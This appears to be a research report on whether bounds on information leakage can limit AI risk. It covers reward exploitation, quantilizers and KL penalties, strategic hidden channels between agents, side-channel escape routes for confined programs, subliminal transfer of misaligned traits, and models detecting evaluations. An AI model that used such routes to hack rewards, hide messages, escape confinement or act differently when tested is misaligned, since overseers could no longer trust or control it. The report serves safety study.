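For example, suppose an agent can do its job for a reward of 1 or try one of two switches. One switch exploits a flaw in the reward system, giving a reward of 10 and causing a disaster. The other gives a reward of −20. The agent doesn't know which is which, so trying a switch is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average. Under the optimal policy, the agent does its job and the probability of disaster is zero.

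The agent was safe before the leak only because a wrong guess about the flaw carried a high penalty. If one leaked bit identifies the flaw, the optimal policy is to exploit the flaw. The probability of disaster then rises from 0 to 1, whereas doubling it would have left it at 0.

The bound for the whole class remains true. A policy that picks a switch at random causes the disaster half the time, so p is at least 1/2, and one leaked bit can double that to 1. In general, λ bits can make a disaster certain only if some blind policy would cause it with probability at least 2^(−λ). A designer can therefore use the bound by considering how likely the most dangerous blind policy is to cause the disaster, even if the agent has no reason to follow that policy. This works when a lock with a long code prevents the harm, but not when the agent could cause harm at any time and refrains only because of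 its goals.

A theorem in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* seems to offer a gentler limit. Compared with acting blindly, observing a system lets a controller reduce the system's entropy by at most as many extra bits as the controller learns. Yet according to *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a single observed bit can unlock arbitrarily many bits of control if the world already works like a lock.

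Suppose the right switch sets 1,000 random bits to zero and the wrong one does nothing. An agent that knows the right switch removes all 1,000 bits of uncertainty, while one that guesses leaves about 500 on average. The theorem still holds because its baseline is the most uncertainty that a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution, including one where the right switch is always the same. In that case, a blind controller could remove all 1,000 bits.

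### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can limit how far an agent's behaviour departs from that of someone they trust, instead of limiting what the agent learns. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), weighted by the base distribution.

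A q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any particular action. If costs are never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For q = 1/1,024, the factor is 1,024, the same as for ten leaked bits.

The resemblance arises because an agent can come close to quantilizing by drawing 1,024 actions from the base distribution and taking the best, and specifying which one takes ten bits. Each draw is disastrous with probability p, so the chance that the agent picks a disastrous action is at most 1,024p, however it chooses.

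Unlike a theorem about optimal policies, this guarantee needs no assumption about what the agent would gain from a disaster, but it does need a base distribution that is already safe. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that it also needs a limit on how much the stated reward can underestimate the true one. If true performance can differ from the stated reward by any amount in either direction, only an agent that imitates the demonstrators exactly has a guarantee.

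MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. A device that leaks in every round loses its safety margin in the same way. If the agent instead quantilizes over complete policies, the factor of 10 applies only once, but the agent has to rank complete policies.

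Carey tested learned quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a stated reward that differed from true performance. In pinball, for example, an agent could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited such flaws in all three games, and the quantilizers achieved better true performance than these agents. However, the quantilizers clearly outperformed plain imitation only in a hopping game, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. The theorem applies to an exact quantilizer, but Carey's agents were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they too had an abstraction gap.

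### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models, uses a looser limit than a quantilizer does. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements, then train the language model to earn a high reward while penalising its KL divergence from the original model. This penalty limits only an average over actions, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become.

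A bound on KL divergence can allow a much higher risk of disaster than a bound on the probability ratio. Suppose the base model causes a disaster with probability one in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 can raise this to at most two in a billion. By this report's calculation, a policy whose KL divergence from the base model is one bit can cause the disaster about 4% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' disaster probabilities is then about 25 bits, but KL divergence is an average over the policy's outcomes, and it stays low because disasters are still uncommon.

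Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how this can make the limit useless. They treat the learned reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If extreme errors are common enough to make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Their reward comes from rare, enormous errors, and they may be no more useful than the base model.

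For example, suppose that under the base model the reward exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t³. A new policy can raise the average reward by about 10 or more by producing such responses with probability 10/t:

- If t is 10,000, the policy makes these responses a billion times as likely, but they still occur only 0.1% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.001 × 30 = 0.03 bits.
- If t is a million, the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 bits.

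The policy can therefore move closer to the base model while exploiting larger errors. If the reward were instead light-tailed, exceeding t with probability 2^(−t), the same strategy would require a divergence of about 10 bits from the base model however large t was.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, loosening the KL penalty can raise utility without limit, provided that utility has no upper limit. They scored tens of thousands of sampled token sequences with two open reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while increasing the KL divergence by about 19 bits. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences,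 and Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice are probably not independent of utility.

Their results also apply to a form of quantilizing in which an agent picks at random from responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the reward are independent of utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, average utility falls back to that of the base model as the threshold rises and quantilization becomes stronger.

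KL limits have another problem when the base model only imitates the people designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. If the people never take an action but the imitator gives it a small probability, an agent identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

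They prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has observed and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then maximise the agent's reward, and nothing observed so far rules this out. If this explanation takes Δ more bits to describe than an ordinary one, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight. An agent can then follow the reward-maximising policy after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits.

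If Δ were 40, a lifetime limit above 40 bits would permit that policy with certainty. Over a million actions, 40 bits averages 0.00004 bits per action. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent with a KL penalty relative to the language model Mixtral, and found that the agent exploited Mixtral's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version would take too much computation to run.

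### One bit chosen for maximum harm

A sender that can choose what to leak creates a further problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) starts from a puzzle that the computer scientist Butler Lampson published in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, whose owner should receive a bill but not the data. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. If the customer can't calculate the bill independently, the remaining defence is to limit how much information the bill can carry.

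Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on leakage may not reduce the harm much when the program and its owner are strategic agents. Suppose a program processes a million-bit medical record and can bill the customer either $100.00 or $100.01. An ordinary program might leak an arbitrary bit of the record, which would probably be useless. A strategic program can use the bill to reveal whether the customer has a particular diagnosis. If the program and its owner both know which diagnosis matters most, the bill doesn't also have to indicate which diagnosis it refers to.

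He concludes that a limit on leaked bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of the following is true:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The channel can carry less information than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary limits on the channel often satisfy the last condition when harm requires leaking many bits, such as an entire medical record, but rarely when it depends on one yes-or-no fact. For example, whether a customer has a particular diagnosis carries one bit of entropy if half of all customers have it, and 0.08 bits if only 1% do.

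This is consistent with the guessing argument, which covers any λ bits, however cleverly the sender chooses them, because that argument limits harm relative to what the receiver could do without the leak. If the owner needs a 30-bit code to empty the customer's bank account, one leaked bit raises the chance of success on a single try from about one in a billion to about two in a billion. If the owner only needs to know whether the customer has a diagnosis that half of all customers have, a guess is already right half the time, and one leaked bit lets the owner know for certain.

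The case of a diagnosis that 1% of customers have is like the example with the switches. Suppose the owner is an insurer that wants to reject customers with the diagnosis. Even without a leak, it could harm all of them by rejecting everybody, but this would be too expensive to be attractive because it would lose 99 profitable customers for each unprofitable one. A leak lets it reject only the customers it wants to avoid.

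Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, express such differences with a gain function, which specifies how much an attacker benefits from each possible guess, including a guess about a single property of the secret. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this work but objects that its models fix the gain function in advance, while strategic agents can choose which fact to leak. The 2^λ bound partly addresses this objection because it holds for every gain function whose values are never negative. However, the bound is weak for gain functions that already give the attacker a large expected gain without a leak.

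By the guessing argument, a leakage bound also limits harm when even the most harmful blind strategy does so little damage that 2^λ times as much would be tolerable. Designers can use this condition without knowing how strategic the agents are or what they have in common, but they have to count every message. If each bill carries one bit, 30 bills can cancel a one-in-a-billion guarantee.

Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, and his evidence concerns its separate parts. He cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without communicating, and proven methods for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The evidence that agents can build hidden channels themselves is preliminary. He recommends designing systems so that undetected communication cannot cause unacceptable harm, which in practice means restricting what agents can do. These restrictions also keep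 p small in the guessing argument.

### Can outside facts leak into a program?

It may be possible to make λ zero for information that leaks into a program. David Dalrymple's *Side-channels* argues that inward and outward leakage are fundamentally different. Someone outside a computer can measure its side channels, which are very hard to suppress, but a program that computes a fixed mathematical function has no instruments for measuring the world outside. If the computer works correctly, the output depends only on the function and its inputs, regardless of the computer's surroundings.

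Dalrymple thinks this could prevent an AI system built for a specific task from learning any particular facts about, say, virology or human psychology. Developers would have to train the system only on data that would be just as likely in a very different universe, such as games of Go that it plays against itself. They would also have to run it deterministically, with error-correcting memory and without access to a clock, a network or random numbers. He stresses that neither happens by default and that the usual collections of web text don't meet the first requirement.

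Commenters on his post raised three main objections:

1. **Floating-point arithmetic.** Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In a common number format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. If a computer divides a long sum among eight processor cores, the rounding errors can reveal how it did so. A program might combine such clues to identify its hardware and look for a weakness.
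2. **Hardware faults.** Cosmic rays, heat and flaws in memory chips can change the result of a computation. Error correction makes these faults rarer but does not eliminate them.
3. **Hidden timers.** Spectre, a class of attacks on processors, lets a confined program read data that it should not be able to access, usually by measuring time. Removing the clock may not be enough if the program can build another. One commenter suggested using rowhammer, in which repeated access to one part of a memory chip changes bits nearby. The number of accesses needed might reveal how long another instruction takes.

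Dalrymple replied that most features of floating-point arithmetic are natural enough for many alien computers to share them, and that developers should filter out the less natural ones. A commenter answered that each design choice still reveals a few bits, and that nobody knows how many an AI system would need. The guessing argument partly answers this by limiting how much a given number of bits can help. If every program in the class has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a working attack without these clues, ten bits of clues raise the limit to about one in a million. But the original one-in-a-billion limit could be hard to establish, because it has to cover every program that training might produce.

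Dalrymple cited a study that found between 0.2 and 20 hardware memory errors per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. He estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours, which implies at most 0.06 expected errors. A training run 100 times as long would have at most six expected errors. He added that such errors are close to random, so a program could learn almost nothing about life on Earth from them.

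The dispute about hidden timers is harder to settle. Dalrymple argued that Spectre attacks need a source of nondeterminism, such as a clock or shared memory, and that a strictly deterministic system would provide none. Programs on blockchains already run this way, because thousands of computers have to agree on every result. His critic replied that this argument is partly circular, because although determinism rules out inward leakage, an undiscovered hardware flaw could make a supposedly deterministic computer nondeterministic.

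As with Micali and Reyzin's leakage function, the mathematical claim is sound, but it is uncertain whether a physical machine satisfies its assumption. Developers can test this assumption better than most assumptions in leakage proofs, by running the same program on different computers in different places and comparing the results bit by bit. Any difference shows that something other than the inputs affected the computation. Matching results support the assumption but don't prove it, because a program might exploit a flaw that all the computers share or that appears only rarely.

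Dalrymple's defence suits a closed system that plays Go much better than it suits an agent that reads email or searches the web. Such an agent needs outside facts to do its job. It receives them as ordinary percepts, and neither determinism nor a limit on infiltration restricts what arrives that way.

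## Can what training leaves in a model be counted as bounded leakage?

Training gives an AI system most of its information about the world, along with some habits that nobody intended. To treat those habits as leakage, we have to identify the source of the information and its receiver. The source is the training data together with the training procedure, which includes the starting weights, the order of the examples and any reward model. The receiver is the set of weights that training produces, so the information leaks into the agent rather than out to an observer.

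An ideal agent such as AIXI also learns from what it observes, so a model's dependence on its data is a training artifact only if the ideal agent would not share it. For example, an ideal agent would learn the capital of France from the same text as an assistant, but it would not acquire ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which depended on how one reward happened to score its answers.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides what a model has stored about its training data into generalization, which concerns the process that produced the data, and unintended memorization, which concerns the particular dataset. Unintended memorization is the number of bits by which the model shortens a description of the dataset for someone who already knows the true process. For example, a model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorized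 it from a training example or may have calculated it by multiplying.

The proposal would be to limit such information to λ bits and prove how much of the ideal agent's guarantee remains. Two theorems about learning come close to this.

### How far a training score can mislead

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) treats learning as a channel from a dataset to a model. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one example. The generalization error is the model's expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution minus its average loss on the training examples.

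If the model did not depend on its training examples, its expected loss on them would equal its expected loss on fresh ones. Any expected gap between the two must come from the dependence, which suggests measuring the dependence in bits. Xu and Raginsky prove that this gap, the expected generalization error, is at most √(2σ²I/n), where n is the number of independent training examples and I is the mutual information between the dataset and the model, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The number σ describes how widely the loss varies, and it can be set to 1/2 if the loss always lies between 0 and 1.

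With a million examples and 10,000 nats, the bound is √(0.5 × 10,000/1,000,000), or about 0.07. If such a model gets 5% of its training examples wrong on average, it will get at most about 12% of new ones wrong on average. The bound depends only on the ratio of I to n, so it stays the same for any number of examples if the leak is a hundredth of a nat per example.

The result extends an earlier one by Russo and Zou, who considered a choice among a finite number of models. Picking the best of 1,000 fixed models reveals at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, about the data. With 10,000 examples, the chosen model's score can be off by at most 0.019 on average.

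For a deterministic learning algorithm, the mutual information I can be infinite, as *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) points out. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) gives a bound that can still work, because it uses the information the model carries about each example separately.

### From average errors to rare ones

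Mutual information is an average, so it has the same weakness here as it had for leaked keys. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that k bits of mutual information can raise the probability of a bad event from δ to k/(2 log₂(1/δ)). A single bit can therefore raise a one-in-a-billion probability to about 1.7%.

They use max-information instead, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the model can raise the probability of any particular dataset. If it is k bits, any bad event that involves the dataset and the model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be if the model were paired with a dataset independent of the one that produced it. An approximate version of the definition adds a small error β to this limit. When k bits are enough to describe every model that training could produce, a similar limit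 follows from the argument about guessing leaked bits.

Suppose again that there are a million training examples, and let the bad event be that a model makes no mistakes on them although its true error rate is at least 1%. For a model fixed in advance, this event has probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁵⁰. If the max-information is 10,000 nats, training produces such a model with probability at most e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ × e⁻¹⁰⁰⁵⁰ = e⁻⁵⁰, which is negligible. With another 51 nats, the bound would exceed 1 and no longer limit the probability.

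Developers can limit max-information by limiting the influence of each training example. A learning algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of eᵋ. Dwork and colleagues prove that such an algorithm's max-information is at most εn nats for n training examples, however large the model is. With ε = 0.01 and a million training examples, the limit is the 10,000 nats of the earlier example. If the training examples are independent and β is one in a billion, a stronger theorem lowers the limit to about 83 nats.

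Testing also leaks information about the test set into the final model when developers keep the versions that do well on it. One remedy Dwork and colleagues propose is to answer only yes or no to each question about the test set. If at most five of 1,000 answers are "no", about 8 trillion sequences of answers are possible, so 43 bits are enough to record which one occurred. A device that erases itself after a failed check also limits leakage by limiting the number of possible histories.

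### How many bits fit in a model

If training has no built-in limit on the leak, the obvious upper bound is how much the weights can store. Morris and colleagues measured this by training models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and can be predicted only if the model stores them. They enlarged the dataset until the number of stored bits stopped growing. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

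Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports two to four bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least two bits per parameter in a small add-on to a language model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter when models had to memorize random labels. The figure evidently depends on the model and the task.

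None of these figures is small enough to make the bounds useful. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 2.5 billion nats. With a million training examples, Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data is then about 35, and at 0.8 bits per parameter it is still about 17. For a loss between 0 and 1, that gap can never exceed 1. The max-information bound is also uninformative, because it multiplies a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴⁵⁰⁰ by 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which gives a number far above 1.

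Getting the first bound back down to 0.07 would take about 250 billion independent examples. Language models are initially trained on that much text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If every token were an independent example, the bound would be 0.026. But the words of a document depend on one another, and if we count documents of 1,000 tokens as the examples, the bound is 0.82. After initial training, developers often shape a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on only thousands of examples.

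These calculations use a model's capacity as an upper bound on what it stores about its data, and it may store much less. So they show only that counting parameters cannot establish that large models generalize well, not that these models generalize badly.

### Right on every example for the wrong reason

Suppose developers train a delivery robot in buildings where every parcel shelf is green. The robot could learn a policy of going to parcels or a policy of going to green things. Both policies work perfectly in training and in any new building of the same kind, so both have a generalization error of zero. They differ only in a building with green fire doors. Xu and Raginsky's bound concerns the gap between performance on the training data and on fresh data from the same distribution, so it does not distinguish the two policies, however small the mutual information I is.

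Even zero leakage would not make a robot perform well. A robot that ignored its training data would have no generalization error, because it would do equally badly on training examples and new ones.

The max-information bound covers any bad event, but it is uninformative when the event concerns only the model, such as the robot's goal being green things. Pairing the model with a fresh dataset does not change the probability p of such an event, so the theorem guarantees only that p is at most 2ᵏ·p, which is true of any probability. (This observation and the robot are additions to the sources.) In the example, the training procedure rather than the data determines which goal the robot acquires, and neither bound counts information that comes from the procedure.

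### Owls in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Their work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls."
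2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might reply 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. The researchers throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student in Cloud and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The trait also passed through computer code. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

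Going from 12% to 60% is a factor of five, which by the guessing argument takes only about 2.3 bits of leakage. A dataset of 25,800 replies, the size Feng and colleagues used, with up to ten three-digit numbers in each, can carry about 2.6 million bits. Limiting the data's length enough to block 2.3 bits would leave nothing to train on. The teacher also had no need to choose what to leak, unlike the sender in the strategic confinement problem.

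A filter that looks for suspicious numbers is a weak distinguisher. The numbers from an owl-loving teacher may look the same to a person as those from an ordinary one, but a student with the right starting weights responds to them differently. We would have to include that student among the observers before claiming, in the cryptographers' sense, that the data reveal nothing about the trait.

### Why the starting model matters

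Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain the transfer. It assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step. A simplified version follows.

Let d be the teacher's small change in weights and, for any input, let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about g·d. A student that imitates this output moves its own weights by a positive multiple of (g·d)g. The dot product of that movement with d is the same multiple of (g·d)², which can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

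For example, if d is (1, 2) and g is (3, 1), then g·d is 5 and the student moves in the direction (15, 5). The dot product of this direction with d is 15 + 10 = 25, which is 5². A student that starts from different weights has a different g for the same input. If that g is (−3, 1), the same signal of 5 moves the student in the direction (−15, 5). Its dot product with d is −5, so this student moves away from the teacher's trait.

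*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for networks that recognize handwritten digits, and notes that a real teacher takes many steps instead of one. It also finds that the number of outputs the student imitates limits how many directions of the teacher's change the student can pick up.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) uses such a network to test whether the argument holds over many steps. The network has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits with the ordinary ten outputs, and the student then learned to copy only the three extra ones, on images of random noise. Although the student had never been trained on real digits, it recognized 55% of them on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

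At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction the student moved with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, but agreed slightly on 78% of steps. When they removed this agreement, the student copied the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10%. A temporary KL penalty that kept the student near its starting behaviour reduced accuracy only to 49%.

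How much gets through also depends on the network. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a teacher to confuse pictures of trousers with pictures of sandals, then trained a student to copy only the teacher's answers about digits. A small, simple network passed on about 41% of the confusion, two convolutional networks passed on almost none, and a simulated quantum network passed on 95%. Zhang and Chen also estimate how much of the relevant change in the teacher's weights is visible in its digit answers, and their estimate correctly ranks the networks by how much confusion they passed on. This is perhaps the closest thing to a measured leakage function for training, but calculating it requires access to the weights and knowing which trait to look for.

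In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace subliminal learning in language models to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The teacher's instruction shifts its activity in roughly that direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift while the teacher wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

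*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a related method can pass sycophancy or misalignment to different student models through carefully selected examples of preferred and rejected answers. A developer therefore can't rely on a different starting model to block every hidden trait.

### Smaller changes, stronger leaks

Feng and colleagues found that a student with fewer adjustable numbers picked up more from its teacher, which is evidence against using capacity to measure a leak. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the smallest correction, of rank 1, has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. After training on the same 25,800 replies from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its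 favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights adjustable.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reported that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which has to be larger at low ranks. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose.

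Penalties on large changes to the weights also strengthened the transfer, as did more data, provided the examples were new rather than repeated. A stronger KL penalty had the same effect in experiments with selected preference data. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these restrictions favour simple solutions. A general preference for cats may be a simpler way to reproduce the teacher's numbers than thousands of separate adjustments.

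This is a serious problem for the proposal. Fewer adjustable numbers lower the ceiling on I, and more examples raise n, so both make Xu and Raginsky's bound tighter, yet both made the hidden trait stronger. The bound isn't wrong. The student has learned something true about the process that produced its data, which is that a cat-loving model wrote the numbers, and it would predict fresh numbers from the same teacher equally well. In Morris and colleagues' terms, the trait belongs to generalization, not to unintended memorization. Differential privacy doesn't help much either, because it limits what a model learns from each example, and a trait like this is spread thinly over all of them. (Feng and colleagues don't discuss these bounds.)

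Counting the leak from each part of a dataset separately can also fail. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating that all came with a particular instruction. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before. When they mixed in clean examples without the instruction, so that only a fifth of the data was bad, the rate rose to 16%. The clean examples seem to have taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction. Max-information adds up across steps only if the limit for each step holds for every possible result of the earlier steps, and testing the bad examples alone does not establish that.

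The procedure can even supply the trait by itself. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models without a teacher on uniformly random numbers, but skipped certain numbers when calculating the loss. This changed which animal the models named as their favourite. They describe the work as preliminary. The numbers contained no trait for a filter to find, so the information must have come from the choice of which numbers to skip.

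Such leaks can be easy to miss. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt (a standing instruction) that called the student ChatGPT. When asked for its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under one that called it Qwen. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour, which makes accidental transfer less worrying. But somebody who tested this student only under the second prompt would probably have missed the preference, even without any attempt by the student to recognize a test.

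### A network without a specification

A more basic objection to the whole proposal is that in Micali and Reyzin's pair (L, A), the abstract machine A comes first. AES, for example, is a published algorithm, so anyone can calculate what a chip running it should output, and whatever else the chip reveals is leakage. Nobody wrote down an algorithm for a trained network to carry out, so there is no A to measure its leakage against.

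We could let A be whatever function the trained weights compute. Then the network implements A perfectly, and goblins are part of the specification. We could instead let A be an ideal agent such as AIXI, but nobody can compute what AIXI would do. We could also let A be "a helpful assistant", which is easier to recognize but isn't an algorithm.

Morris and colleagues face a version of this problem when they measure memorization of real text, because nobody knows the true process that produces text. As a substitute, they use a larger model of the same family, trained on much more data. If this reference model gives a training sentence a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the smaller model gives it 2⁻²⁰, the smaller model has memorized 30 bits of it. If the reference model has also memorized the sentence and gives it 2⁻²⁰, the measured amount is zero, because the method counts any artifact the two models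 share as part of the ideal.

The best reply is to state the ideal as a property instead of an algorithm, as cryptographers often do. The game for digital signatures requires only that no attacker can forge a signature, so any algorithm that achieves this qualifies. Dwork and colleagues' theorem likewise works for any bad event one can define. Cloud and colleagues compared students of owl-loving teachers with students of ordinary ones by counting how often each named the owl, and they didn't need to know how an ideal student works to do so.

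A property is a much weaker standard than an algorithm, though. AIXI's optimality is a theorem about one specific agent, and it doesn't apply to a model just because the model never reveals a password. There is also no ideal behaviour for a simulator to imitate, so nobody can prove that training left nothing else behind. The guarantee covers only the properties someone has listed, and it is unlikely that anyone had listed a property about goblins before GPT-5.1 launched.

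The bound also needs a starting probability, which is how often the bad event would happen without the leak. In the owl case, researchers can measure it by training students on numbers from an ordinary teacher. For a wrongly learned goal, they would need a training process known to produce the right goal, and a way to check that it had done so.

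## Can a test be made indistinguishable from deployment?

Before developers release a model, they test it to estimate how often it will misbehave in use. The estimate is reliable only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a test can leak the fact that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The leak runs from the testers to the model, and researchers can measure it by asking models to tell tests from real tasks.

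### A game for testers

In the q-sim game, an attacker tries to tell a chip's real power traces from fake ones produced by a simulator. A similar game works for AI tests, with the tester as the simulator and the model as the attacker. The adaptation and the bound that follows from it are this report's own.

1. A challenger flips a coin and gives the model either a test or a real task from deployment.
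2. The model works on the task with whatever tools it has, and the challenger records the interaction.
3. The model says whether the task was real.

Suppose no policy in some class has an advantage above ε in this game. Take the model's own policy and add a final step that searches the record for bad behaviour, then answers "real" if it finds any and "test" otherwise. This new policy answers "real" exactly when the model misbehaves. Its advantage is how much more often it answers "real" on real tasks than on tests, which is therefore the deployment failure rate minus the test failure rate. If the class contains this policy, the deployment failure rate is at most the test failure rate plus ε.

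For example, suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 1% of tests and 3% of real tasks. Anyone who reads the records can use the deletions to tell the two apart with an advantage of 0.02. If ε were 0.005, an agent that did this in 1% of tests could do it in at most 1.5% of real tasks.

The argument doesn't depend on why the model behaves differently, so it covers both a model that hides its misbehaviour from testers and one that fails more often in deployment because real tasks are messier. But it does require bad behaviour to be recognizable from the record, so the final step fails if an agent can plant a software flaw that no policy in the class can find.

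### What detection scores imply

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from deployment. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from deployment. The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real task, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model was still below a simple human baseline.

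To use the bound, we must convert the AUC into an advantage. If the suspicion scores for tests and for real tasks follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.83 means their averages are 1.35 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them flags 75% of tests and 25% of real tasks, which is an advantage of 0.5. Even without the normal distributions, an AUC of 0.83 implies that some cut-off has an advantage of at least 0.42.

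This makes the bound useless. If a model fails in 0.1% of tests, the bound allows it to fail in up to 50.1% of real tasks. To lower that limit to 0.2%, ε would have to be 0.001, or an AUC of about 0.5007.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. For each of the three commercial developers, the newest model scored highest. The table converts some of their results in the same way.

| Model | AUC | Advantage under the normal model |
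|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The scores also depend on which questions researchers ask. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which they chose for their performance and cost with GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, and found that using a fixed set could lower a model's AUC by up to 0.08.

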